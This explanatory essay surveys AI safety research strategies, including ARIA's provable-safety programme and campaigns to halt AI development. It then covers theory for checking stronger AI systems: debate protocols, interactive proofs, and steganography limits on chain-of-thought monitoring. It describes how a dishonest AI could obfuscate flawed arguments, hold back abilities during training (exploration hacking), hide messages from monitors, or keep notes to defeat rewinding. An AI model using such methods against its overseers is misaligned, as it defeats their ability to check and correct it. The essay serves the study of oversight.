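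Dickson's best example concerns machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two advocates of provable safety, had proposed that such machines should operate only with a proof of safety. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to measure a whole human body in detail and then simulate the virus's effects on it over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even with a proof, a buyer would struggle to establish that the actual machine matched the one in the proof, down to its wiring.

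Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being complete, as long as everything it implies is true. For example, a model that only puts a 50-degree upper limit on a temperature doesn't predict the temperature, but it can support a proof that nothing will overheat. Formal methods researchers call this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows for everything that could happen and some things that could not. For the virus, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which means modelling interactions across a patch of cell membrane about 200 nanometres wide. If none could, the virus cannot infect people, so there is no need to simulate the body.

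She admits that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies and that it is beyond current abilities. The same problem affects models generally, because a model can always be made sound by allowing for more possibilities, but nothing can be proved from one that allows for everything. Commenting on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that anyone could build models both sound and informative enough for important safety properties. Omohundro defended the DNA proposal by narrowing it. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine could not make any others. This is much more feasible, but it relies on the board's judgement for the part of the problem that Dickson thought impossible.

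To handle errors in the model, Ammann would add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two differ. In one such design, the proof only has to show that the backup could still recover over the next two steps. Hatfield-Dodds objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. He is wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is.

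His complaint about scope is harder to answer. He wrote that advocates discuss well-understood fields such as power grids when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but dangerous general-purpose AI when asked why guarantees matter. Ammann herself doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She answers that many narrow applications could together provide broad protection, particularly if they secured critical infrastructure. That would protect people from some of what a dangerous AI might do, but it wouldn't show how to make a general-purpose assistant safe.

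#### ARIA changes its plan

Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole approach "vaporware", and another commenter replied that the ARIA projects would test it. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to train verifiable AI systems before the projects could fully do so. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that much of what a specialised machine learning team would develop would soon be available anyway. When applications were about to close, he told colleagues that he would probably not select any team, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

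The revised plan followed in May 2026, when Ammann was running the programme. The second version of *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) moves the £18 million that ARIA had set aside for machine learning into open-source tools that teams of AI agents can use to write, store and check proofs. Ammann also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its initial focus is cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an open call for work in that field. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

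ARIA has moved first to software, where its critics' objections about modelling the world are weakest. A program consists of symbols and exact rules, and its specification need not describe a human body. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA did not say that its critics had been right, and it still lists power grids and medical devices as later applications.

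The US military research agency DARPA has also put formally verified software in real vehicles, in a project called HACMS. The verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. The obstacle to wider use was the labour of writing proofs, which grows steeply with the size of a program. AI may remove much of that labour. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Proof checkers are also better than ordinary tests for training AI systems, because a program that passes the tests can still fail the proof checker.

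This alternative has the best record of the three for producing guarantees that engineers can use. Hatfield-Dodds supports it but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He argues that learned systems will continue to outperform explicit programs at many tasks, so companies will use them and somebody will have to deal with the risks. He also doesn't think people can avoid the problem by building AI only as a tool, with no ability to act, because someone will ask the tool for the best next action, connect its answers to a robot and run the whole thing in a loop. One reader replied that better security does help AI safety, by making it harder for a hostile state to steal an advanced model.

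ARIA's new plan also depends on some progress in alignment. One of Ammann's open questions is whether developers will still be able to steer the most advanced models through 2030, because that affects how much help the programme can get from AI. The proof checker catches false proofs whatever the AI's motives, but it can't detect when a specification leaves out something important. AI systems will increasingly help to write these specifications, and ARIA is funding better ways for people to audit them.

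ARIA has also funded a lot of theory, mostly category theory and logic, which researchers hope to use to describe software, machines and uncertain environments in a common language. One project, by Vanessa Kosoy, was on the learning theory of AI safety and has now closed. As an alternative to the Alignment Project, ARIA's programme therefore differs mainly in what it tries to prove things about.

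### Buying time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to work on alignment, and it long recruited researchers with a strong mathematical background. In 2023 it changed its strategy, and its first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people (MIRI, 2024). It continued some research, including on alignment, but expected policy and communications to take priority. It had also become less hopeful that technical work would have time to succeed if policy failed. According to a copy of MIRI's research page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, its main effort is still to halt the development of increasingly general AI, and its researchers study the technical questions that such a policy raises.

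MIRI's shift from alignment research to advocacy is notable because its staff had strong reasons to want theory to succeed. It doesn't settle how other theorists will fare, since MIRI pursued its own research programme and AI systems could do much less of the mathematics in 2023 than they can now. The shift was also a financial risk, because at the end of 2024 MIRI did not know how many of the funders who had supported its research in 2019 would pay for advocacy.

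Some donors have reasoned in the same way. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) sees a "disturbingly high" probability that alignment research will come too late for superintelligent AI, and favours groups that lobby for a pause or a slowdown. For a donor with limited money, the argument holds even if theory has some value, as long as another year before superintelligence is worth more than whatever another group of theorists would prove in the time available.

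David Krueger, a deep learning professor, also puts politics first. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* recounts that he spent six months helping to establish the UK's AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, which runs the Alignment Project. On the Future of Life Institute's page about him, he writes that technical research may be important but is "unlikely to play a decisive" role, because AI poses an unprecedented problem of global coordination. He has since founded a nonprofit called Evitable, and in a 2026 interview on the podcast *For Humanity* he argued that less than five years remain to change course. If he is right, a research organisation like Resolution, which needs two years to reach full size, would have to produce results very quickly.

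The obvious objection is that governments won't agree to a halt. Krueger replies in *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* that people who call such a policy too extreme often reason as if the danger weren't real, even when they say it is. He argues that getting rid of advanced AI chips would clearly be worth it to avoid a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years, and that the public may well react accordingly once it understands the risk. He even thinks stopping AI would be easier than regulating it. One reader of the post compared this to trying to stop the Manhattan Project, but that project was secret, whereas voters can object to AI. Still, Krueger's argument shows only what people would do if they came to share his estimate of the risk. The most important question for a funder is how much campaigning it would take to persuade them.

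ARIA's experience gives some reason to doubt that governments would agree to a complete halt. Its gatekeeper plan offered them a share of AI's economic benefits, and Ammann still concluded that timely agreement had become less likely. Governments would have to give up more under a halt. But a halt is a simpler rule than a worldwide system of mathematical checks, and officials could understand it without first agreeing on how to model the world.

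Resolution has much the same fear as the campaigners, that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, but it draws the opposite conclusion about money. Companies are advancing quickly because they have large resources and learn rapidly from their results, and Resolution wants to give rigorous alignment research the same advantages. It also promises to look for evidence of why alignment is hard, which could help the campaigners. A government might be more willing to restrict AI if mathematicians had proved that a widely used safety method cannot work than if they merely distrusted it.

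The two causes also depend on each other. MIRI wants a halt to last until people understand AI far better and can justify their confidence in that understanding, so somebody must do the research in the meantime. A campaigner could answer that the campaign is urgent, while the research can wait for the halt, when there would be more time for it. This is persuasive if campaigning has a good chance of success, but if it has almost none, it is better to fund theory now. Private donors such as Coefficient Giving are also freer to make this choice than UK AISI, since a government research fund would have difficulty paying for campaigns to change government policy.

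### The questions in dispute

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous still divide over where to spend money because they answer several factual questions differently:

- Can a weaker overseer reliably check the work of a stronger AI, and under what assumptions? If every useful scheme turns out to be impossible, the case for a halt becomes much stronger.
- Do those assumptions hold for neural networks as developers train them, or could developers change the training so that they do? Barak and Hatfield-Dodds have most to gain from a negative answer.
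- Will lessons from current models carry over to much more capable ones? The experimenters' case depends on it, and the funders of theory expect important lessons to fail.
- How much of the danger would reach people through software and machines whose safe behaviour they can specify? ARIA's tools can help with that part, but not with persuasion or bad advice.
- How soon will AI surpass people in most fields, and how far can AI speed up theoretical work before then? MIRI and Resolution differ most sharply here.
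- Would governments agree to slow AI development or halt it, and how much would additional money for advocacy raise the chance?

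## Can a weaker judge check a stronger AI? Results from complexity theory

A weak overseer who only reads a strong AI's answer can't check it if it is too long or difficult to follow. An overseer who can also ask questions can check far more, and complexity theorists have spent four decades working out how much more. Their most powerful theorems show that a weak judge can settle extremely hard problems, but they assume AI systems with unlimited computing power. Theorems about more realistic systems cover fewer problems, and most of them require that the answer would still hold despite a few mistakes in the steps leading to it.

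### Questioning an untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and decides from the replies whether to believe its claim. Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look identical to her, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, a prover who can see them always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess and is right half the time. If the judge repeats this 20 times and accepts the claim only if every answer is correct, she will accept a false claim with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

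Theorists ask for completeness, which means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and soundness, which means that no prover, however clever, can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability. The best-known result is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check by interactive proof in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. The two classes are the same, so a verifier can quickly check the result of a computation that would take it far too long to run itself.

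An overseer of AI can rarely use this theorem, because the verifier needs the whole computation as an exact program. The protocol turns the program into polynomials and asks the prover for their values at points that never arise when the program runs. Nobody can write such a polynomial for whether a contract clause is fair. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. A theorem relativises if it stays true whatever oracle the computation consults, and IP = PSPACE does not. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate* that UK AISI's alignment team thinks a result about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety. They also cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. If a computation uses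 a million oracle answers and changing any one would change the result, a verifier who doesn't trust the prover has to check all of them.

### Debate between two AI systems

Adding a second AI to argue the opposite case gets round this impossibility result. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced in *AI safety via debate*. Suppose a prover claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 51,207, when the true total is 51,200. The debate could go like this:

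1. The prover splits the list in half and states a total for each half, say 25,000 and 26,207. The judge checks that these add up to 51,207.
2. Two correct halves would give the correct total, so at least one half is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, here the second half, whose true total is 26,200.
3. The prover splits those 512 numbers into two groups of 256 and states a total for each. The opponent again picks a wrong one.
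4. After ten rounds a single number is left. The prover says that it is 58, the judge looks it up and finds 51, and the opponent wins.

The judge has checked ten additions and one number instead of doing 1,023 additions, and doubling the list would add only one round. If the original total is correct, the prover can give correct totals in every round, and the opponent never has a wrong half to pick.

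Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the primes below an enormous number, where the judge's last task is to test whether one number is prime. They prove more generally that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom the best play in a polynomial-length debate leads to the correct answer. If the judge instead reads one AI's answer and supporting evidence, with no opponent, it can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. The debate theorem also relativises, so it still holds when the judge has to consult human opinion.

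In this idealised setting the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers an answer that a circuit of s logic gates can compute. The prover writes down the value of every gate, and the opponent points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, the gate's value and its two inputs, a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million gates that is about 23 bits. The judge can't do much better, because a judge who reads only ℓ bits can be influenced by at most 2^ℓ different bits, so a question that depends on n facts requires reading at least log₂ n bits. However, a person may need a long time to decide a single bit.

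The theorems in both papers assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Whether debate works in practice depends on what they call its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### Obfuscated arguments

The claim can fail when the debaters have limited computing power, because a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after testing debate with human debaters and judges, but they had no remedy.

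The standard example uses prime numbers. Suppose the prover claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims must be false, but the opponent can't show the judge which one without finding a factor, and much of modern cryptography relies on the belief that nobody can do this efficiently.

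In the debate about 1,024 numbers, the opponent won because it knew which half was wrong. If only one number were false, an opponent who picked halves at random would reach it with probability 1/1,024, and the prover would win almost every time. The 2018 theorem holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number. No real AI system has that much power, so the theorem doesn't cover the systems that people need to oversee.

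### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making the prover write out every step of its argument in a form that a person could check. The opponent reads the whole argument and either accepts it or points to one wrong step, and the judge examines only that step. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can work in reasonable time. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because any false step is written down and can be found.

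People disagree, so the paper also treats human judgement as random. For example, the prover might exclude a caffeine study from a review and state that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in the study. If the opponent objects, raters look at the study, and the prover wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters. Small errors in these shares could add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes that changing the probability of each human judgement by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². K can be as large as T, and the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T.

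Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked this theorem in Lean, so its logic is sound, but the number of ratings it requires can be large even though it is constant. With the constants printed in the paper and K = 1, settling a single objection would take about 20 million ratings. A more careful analysis could probably reduce that number substantially.

A deeper limitation is that somebody must be able to write out the full argument. For a legal contract, the prover would have to justify every clause in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. A very capable AI might reach correct conclusions through reasoning it couldn't break into steps people can follow, and people couldn't use this protocol to confirm those conclusions. The original form of debate was attractive because it examined only one branch of an argument that might be far too large to write down.

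### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into smaller ones, but the opponent is now an estimator that only has to say how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The debate has d levels of splitting, and ρ measures how fragile the argument may be.

1. The prover answers the original question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.
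2. The prover says whether the estimator's current probability p is too low (s = 1), about right (s = 0) or too high (s = −1). It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution for which subclaims are true. Another random draw from this distribution gives each subclaim a truth value, and these together imply a verdict v on the larger claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
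4. The prover receives s(v − p)/ρᵏ, where k is the number of levels still to go, and the estimator loses the same amount.
5. The prover picks the subclaim to discuss next, and the process repeats from the second step. At the last level, v comes from human judgement instead of a random draw.

The payoffs reward the prover for spotting inconsistencies. Suppose ρ is 4, two levels remain, and the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.5. On average, the prover gains (0.9 − 0.5)/16 = 0.025 if it called 0.9 too high and loses the same amount if it called 0.9 too low.

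When the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, the estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the one. The estimator is still certain that the original claim is false, and its probabilities are off by only 0.1 on nearly every subclaim the prover could choose. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't reliably say whether the estimator's probability for a subclaim is too high or too low, and obfuscation barely helps it.

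The same trick could help a dishonest estimator. If a correct argument needs all of its 100 steps, an estimator could deny the conclusion while giving each step a 99% chance of being true, and an honest prover would never catch it in a large error. The protocol rules this out by requiring stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is assigned the wrong truth value with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, a conclusion might follow if most published studies support it. If two thirds do, it takes errors about a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If 50 out of 99 do, a single error is enough, so ρ is 50. For the argument that needs all 100 steps, ρ is 100.

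#### The theorem

The main theorem has two halves. For completeness, suppose that the prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim, and that its splits are ρ-stable. Then an honest prover expects a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful. For soundness, every prover strategy has an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

Pr(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

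where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover that answers wrongly on a tenth of the questions thus earns about a tenth less than an honest one, and training for higher payoffs should favour correct answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best reply. If the prover moves first and the assumptions hold on nearly all questions, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every such equilibrium. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so any particular answer could still be wrong.

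Soundness doesn't require stability. If the prover can find only fragile arguments, it earns little reward even when it is right, and the judge misses a useful answer but doesn't accept a false one. That is the safer error, but it could make the method useless for long chains of reasoning such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for the mathematics and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

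#### What the guarantee costs

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The theorem bounds the estimator's size by a multiple of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each unit of size may include a call to the prover. For ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion. With five levels and ρ = 4, an honest prover's payoff is 1/4,096. To keep the share of wrong answers below 5%, η must then be a hundredth of that payoff, which makes 1/η² about 170 billion. These are upper bounds, and a trained estimator might manage with far less, but nobody could build a system using the theorem's figures.

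The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find the estimator. It constructs one by starting with uniform guesses and repeatedly correcting them wherever the prover could tell them from the true answers. The finished estimator is small enough to run, but each correction requires the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. Ordinary training would have to find an equally good estimator by other means, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

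The theorem's history shows the risk of relying on proofs too early. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. The protocol was still valid after the correction, but any safety case built on the earlier preprint would have relied on a theorem whose proof was wrong.

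### A simpler protocol and its limit

Those three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then improved on the corrected protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the prover can split a claim and say which parts are true. The opponent can either show that the split is too fragile, in which case the prover loses, or pick a part at random for further debate.

The opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It sets the weights so that every set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest possible sum equals the stability number ρ. If the prover's conclusion is false, its false subclaims form one of these sets, so the opponent picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the opponent catches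 a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, one run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer. About 4,700 runs would catch it with 99% probability. Each run can end with a question to a human judge, so this could require thousands of human answers. Following every branch could require far more. If each claim had 99 parts, five levels of splitting would produce more than nine billion final questions.

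The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate and gives stronger guarantees. It works on each individual question instead of on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each side does best by following the rules whatever the other side does. The opponent only has to understand the structure of the argument. It doesn't need to know which subclaims are false or have an estimator that nobody can construct. The prover still has to know the answers to all the subclaims to defend a true claim.

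Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better under the same assumptions. If the opponent and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions, they need a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. In the example with ρ = 4 and five levels, being right 90% of the time takes at least 819 questions. To do better, theorists must assume something about how human judgement works instead of treating it as a black box. The bound applies when each final question is different, so arguments that reuse the same facts may need fewer questions.

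### Checking a single AI

Every form of debate needs one of the two systems to argue for the truth. If both come from the same developer and learned the same bad behaviour, perhaps neither will. Chen, Kalai and Xi, whose work the Alignment Project supported, therefore went back to a single prover. They avoided the impossibility result for single provers by considering only robust computations, whose results stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

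If changing up to 1% of the answers would not affect the result, the prover must falsify more than 1% of them to make a false result look right. A random sample of 460 would then include a false answer about 99% of the time, even if the computation used a million answers. The verifier compares the sampled answers with real human judgements and uses ordinary interactive proofs to check the rest of the computation. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural where people make the judgements, because a conclusion that a few human mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. Li and colleagues show that robust computations of this kind also have a low stability number. Both lines of work thus arrive at nearly the same condition, which suggests that it reflects a real limit on spot checks rather than a quirk of one proof.

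*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the verifier saves the AI prover's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different one, which an overseer couldn't do with a person. The prover can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first. In a small experiment with an image classifier as the oracle, the verifier made about 76 queries to check a computation that would have needed up to 67 million. The protocol fails if the prover can keep notes in storage that the verifier doesn't rewind, and many AI agents now have access to files and the web. Another advantage of the protocol is that it needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues argue against basing oversight on long-standing hardness assumptions, citing recent AI-discovered results against them.

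#### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train a model to give an answer and an interactive proof that it is correct. For example, a model might say that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21 and add that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. Anyone can check that 21 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that no larger number can. Chen and colleagues explain that such models have standard soundness, which means a wrong answer has little chance of passing. Completeness holds only on average, because the model may fail to prove some correct answers. The method applies to problems that already have interactive proofs, which excludes most questions that depend on human judgement.

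Hammond and Adam-Day, in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), study a verifier that is itself a neural network and must learn how to question one or more provers. This could extend interactive proofs to tasks for which nobody can write the verifier's rules by hand, but it weakens the assurance, because soundness then depends on what the verifier has learned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses fixed rules for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The person relies only on checks that a false claim has a limited chance of passing, and ignores how persuasive the model is.

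#### Checking without seeing the data

An employer may need to check an AI's assessment that a worker is fit for a job without seeing the worker's medical records. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no protocol can guarantee this kind of privacy for every computation that consults an oracle, even if the verifier has plenty of time. Suppose an AI claims to know a molecule that passes a series of laboratory tests, which are the oracle in this example. A verifier who doesn't trust the AI has to order at least some of the tests, and doing so reveals the molecule's structure. The result also holds for debate.

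This problem can be avoided if the laboratory, or the doctor in the first example, digitally signs each result. The AI can then prove that it holds genuine signed results without showing them. Signatures also make it possible to check computations that aren't robust quickly and without an honest opponent. They rely on a standard cryptographic assumption and a trusted signer, so they suit laboratory tests better than open-ended questions about an AI's plans.

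### Mistaken judges and uncertain answers

All these protocols assume that the human judge's verdict on the last small question is correct, or at least correct apart from random error. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when debaters must learn from verdicts that are sometimes simply wrong. In its model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards in advance. They see a series of questions, and after each debate they are told only whether their argument persuaded the judge.

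For any constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if every verdict is sound. If k verdicts are corrupt, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. A good method's error rate in debate may therefore stay many times higher than the rate of corrupt verdicts, whereas in ordinary learning from labelled examples it approaches the rate of wrong labels. This is a worst case, and corrupt verdicts may do much less harm in some subjects, but the result is a reason to worry about systematic human errors.

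The same paper describes a problem that debaters can't learn at all when they compete, although they would make only a constant number of mistakes if they cooperated. Training may therefore not find a winning honest strategy even when one exists. Lechner and colleagues also expect the main advantage of advanced AI to come from facts and patterns that AI systems have learned and people haven't, rather than from computing power. If they are right, theorems about problems that are merely slow to compute address only part of the difficulty of checking a stronger AI.

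#### Independent evidence

Stable arguments rest on many pieces of evidence, which give less support if they share a source. Suppose nine studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. If all nine rely on the same dataset and are right or wrong together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. An AI that wanted to mislead a judge could present one weak finding in nine forms.

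UK AISI asks how theorists should model independence and how an overseer could test for it in fields such as engineering or science. The revised definition of stability helps a little because it allows the errors in different subclaims to be correlated, but a judge can't use it to determine whether nine studies are really independent. Human biases are also correlated across judges and over time, so asking more people may not help.

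#### Correct and honest answers

The correctness theorems don't cover questions whose answers nobody can establish. For these, UK AISI would like a guarantee of honesty. It tentatively defines a prover as honest if no small computation that can consult the prover does much better than chance at telling its correct results from its incorrect ones. By this definition, an AI that wrongly predicts next year's harvest can still be honest if no information it had would have exposed the error. An AI that can identify its mistakes when asked about them separately isn't honest. Nobody has yet turned this definition into a theorem. Such a theorem might need less stability and less computing power than a guarantee of correct answers.

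Even honest debate may have other dangers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules and still disclose unwanted information through the transcript.

#### Reaching agreement

Even a perfect check of an AI's answers assumes that people have conveyed what they want. Aran Nayebi's 2025 work, which UK AISI recommends to researchers interested in how difficult alignment is, treats this as a communication problem in which a group of people and AI systems must approximately agree on a list of objectives. Nayebi proves a lower bound on how much they have to communicate, which grows with the number of participants and objectives. More computing power doesn't remove the need for this communication. The bound is a reason not to try to give an AI every human value at once, but a small group that agrees on a few important safety objectives could keep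 the amount of communication manageable.

### Which open problems have answers

UK AISI's list of open problems in complexity theory predates the results of 2026, and several of its questions about debate now have at least partial answers. UK AISI asked whether its original notion of stability was the right one. Li and colleagues' matching upper and lower bounds show that the revised notion is the right one for debates that split claims repeatedly and treat human judgement as a black box. UK AISI also wanted protocols that reach correct answers with less computing power and require less of the prover's ability to judge probabilities. The new protocol removes both difficulties because it has no estimator and the prover no longer chooses where the debate goes next, but it has to be run many times.

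Another question was whether the proof for prover-estimator debate needs an exponential-time algorithm. The new protocol avoids the algorithm but doesn't settle the question. It also remains unknown whether the large factors in the estimator's size are necessary. For protocols with a single prover, UK AISI asked which problems allow provable guarantees and which don't. Guarantees now exist for robust computations and signed oracles, and Barbara and Chiesa's groups have shown that they are impossible for some problems.

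The hardest practical question, how to handle unstable steps in an argument, is still open. UK AISI expects most real computations to include at least one, such as the initial decision about what a vague request means. A mistake there can ruin everything that follows, however well supported the later steps are. UK AISI hopes that accidental mistakes at such points do less harm than deliberate ones, and that theorists can prove guarantees that require less stability by assuming only that the prover avoids deliberate mistakes. It also asks whether redundancy could make fragile arguments stable, as error-correcting codes make unreliable hardware reliable. Chen and colleagues suggest rewording the same question or putting it to several people and taking the majority answer, which works only to the extent that errors in the answers are independent.

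A debater might also hold back its best arguments during training so that the training process never reinforces them. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and wants a protocol that provably prevents it. None of the new protocols does, because their theorems cover how well each side can do and don't address whether a system will try to do its best during training.

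## What can an AI system hide? Results from information theory and cryptography

Debate and interactive proofs help an overseer check what an AI system openly claims. A system could also hide a message inside ordinary-looking text (steganography) or contain a backdoor that no test triggers. Information theorists and cryptographers have proved limits on how well an inspector can detect either. Most of their theorems concern systems that someone designed to deceive.

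### Hidden messages

Cryptographers traditionally explain steganography with two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who plan an escape by letter. The warden, Eve, reads every letter and will separate the prisoners if she suspects a hidden message. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats Eve's task as a statistical test. Alice's innocent letters follow a probability distribution P, and her letters with hidden content follow another distribution, Q. Eve has to decide which distribution a letter came from.

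Cachin measures the difference between the two by their relative entropy,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log (P(c)/Q(c)),

where the sum runs over every possible letter c. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A scheme is ε-secure if D(P‖Q) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

Suppose Alice opens 50% of her innocent letters with a greeting and 60% of the letters with hidden content, and nothing else differs. The relative entropy is then about 0.02 nats per letter. (Nats are the unit for natural logarithms. Cachin uses bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) If a letter is equally likely to have hidden content or not, Eve's best rule is to suspect every letter with a greeting, and she will be right 55% of the time. No detector can do better when the relative entropy ε is 0.02 nats, whatever form the difference takes, because its accuracy can't exceed ½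 + ½√(ε/2).

The relative entropies of independent letters add up. If Alice hides something in either all 50 letters or none of them, the total is 1 nat and the limit on Eve's accuracy rises to about 85%. Eve may not reach that limit; by counting greetings, she would be right about 76% of the time.

Eve does worse if she must never accuse an innocent prisoner. Cachin's bound implies that she then misses hidden content with probability at least e^(−ε), which is 98% for one letter, 37% for 50 and less than 0.01% for 500. If Eve accepts some fixed risk of a false alarm, the best test's miss rate eventually falls about as fast as this minimum, so an imperfect scheme fails if Alice uses it for long enough. Extra letters don't help Eve if the scheme is perfectly secure.

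These calculations assume that Eve knows both distributions. Cachin warns that the model's validity depends on how accurately it describes ordinary messages. For example, an encrypted message looks like random bits, so it is perfectly secure between prisoners who normally exchange random bits, but no warden would allow such exchanges.

### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a second model read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on the tests for a program. Cachin's result gives some reason to hope that this monitoring can work, because a hidden code that slightly distorted the reasoning would become detectable over many answers.

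Nobody knows the distribution of innocent reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that researchers would have to identify the reasoning with hidden content before they could collect samples without it. Innocent reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so samples from one model may be a poor guide to another. The 85% limit for 50 messages therefore applies to a detector that knows the distribution of innocent reasoning, which no real monitor does.

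Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much a piece of reasoning helps its readers instead of how it looks. The auditor gives the reasoning to the model that wrote it and to a trusted model of similar ability, then compares how much each one's performance improves. If the model that wrote it benefits more, the text probably contains something that the trusted model can't read. In one experiment, they trained a model to keep track of coin flips in code words. Its reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points but gave a model that had never seen the code only about 8% of that benefit. A model that knew part of the code gained 37 points. The difference between the two models' gains also shrank when the trusted model had longer to think about the text.

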